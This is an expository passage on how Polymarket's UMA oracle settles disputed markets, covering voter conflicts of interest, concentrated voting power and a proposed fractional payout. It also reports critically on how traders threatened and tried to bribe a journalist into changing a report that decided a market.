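Decentralised prediction markets have long relied on reporters who may have bets on the outcome. Augur, which Peterson and Krug described in 2015, followed trading with a round of arbitration, funded it from trading fees and added a reputation system. Freeman and colleagues say these layers give some protection against attack, but note that Augur's designers gave no theoretical guarantees and did not justify the numbers they chose.

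Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, uses a system called UMA to decide outcomes. Each market has a written rule for deciding the outcome. When the outcome seems clear, somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the answer stands. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) estimates that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed.

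According to The Defiant, a proposal can be challenged twice before the question goes to a vote of UMA token holders. Over two to four days, they submit hidden votes and then reveal them. Those who voted for the losing answer lose some of their tokens. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices with data up to September 2026, describes the same procedure.

This is a version of output agreement, because voters do best by matching the majority. Hiding the votes is meant to stop people from copying one another, but voters can still talk. Bloomberg's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous crypto traders working out the answers in an online chatroom. Barron's (2026) found that the price in a market about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping seemed to move because someone with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a "yes" on the chat platform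 Discord. Two other voters had bet on "no", and both voted "no".

Barron's also took a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the market in question, and in every case the vote matched the bet. This shows that UMA does not keep arbiters and traders separate. It does not prove that anyone voted dishonestly, because a person who sincerely reads the rule as "no" would both bet and vote that way. The *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of one in five disputes is much lower, so the true rate is uncertain. The Defiant reports from the same investigation that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets.

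UMA's main defence is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain from it. This defence is weaker if a few people already hold enough tokens. In June 2026, a market with $345 million at stake depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that nine token holders controlled half the voting power.

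Freeman and colleagues propose paying each share the fraction of "yes" votes, which would lower the stakes in such disputes. Suppose a holder with 10% of the votes owns 100,000 shares and could tip the result. A false vote would gain the holder $100,000 if each share paid $1 or nothing, as is usual, and $10,000 under their proposal. But their formula counts every arbiter equally, and if votes were concentrated, the largest holders would need much larger payments to stay honest.

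The number of disputes is growing. Outlook Money cites Bloomberg figures showing that this process settled 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and that the 230 contracts had more than $1 billion in total trading.

### Pressure on a source

Traders can also try to change the evidence before any vote takes place. On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, and Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, briefly reported it. Traders had bet over $14 million on a Polymarket question about whether Iran would strike Israel that day. An intercepted missile did not count as a strike under the question's rule.

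In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how several people asked him to change his report to say that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen. Someone circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree. A journalist at another outlet told him that an acquaintance, who admitted to betting on Polymarket, had offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change. A man then sent Fabian death threats, writing that he was about to cost him and others $900,000 and mentioning specific details about Fabian's neighbourhood, parents and family.

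This market's outcome was supposed to depend on where the missile fell, which no trader could change. But its settlement relied on reports of the event, and a reporter is easier to influence than the event itself. The fake screenshot was also the kind of forged evidence that an evidence market would have to detect, and it was aimed at anyone checking whether the original report still stood.

Fabian left the report unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. In an interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Fabian said he had at least considered revising the report. He also worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings.
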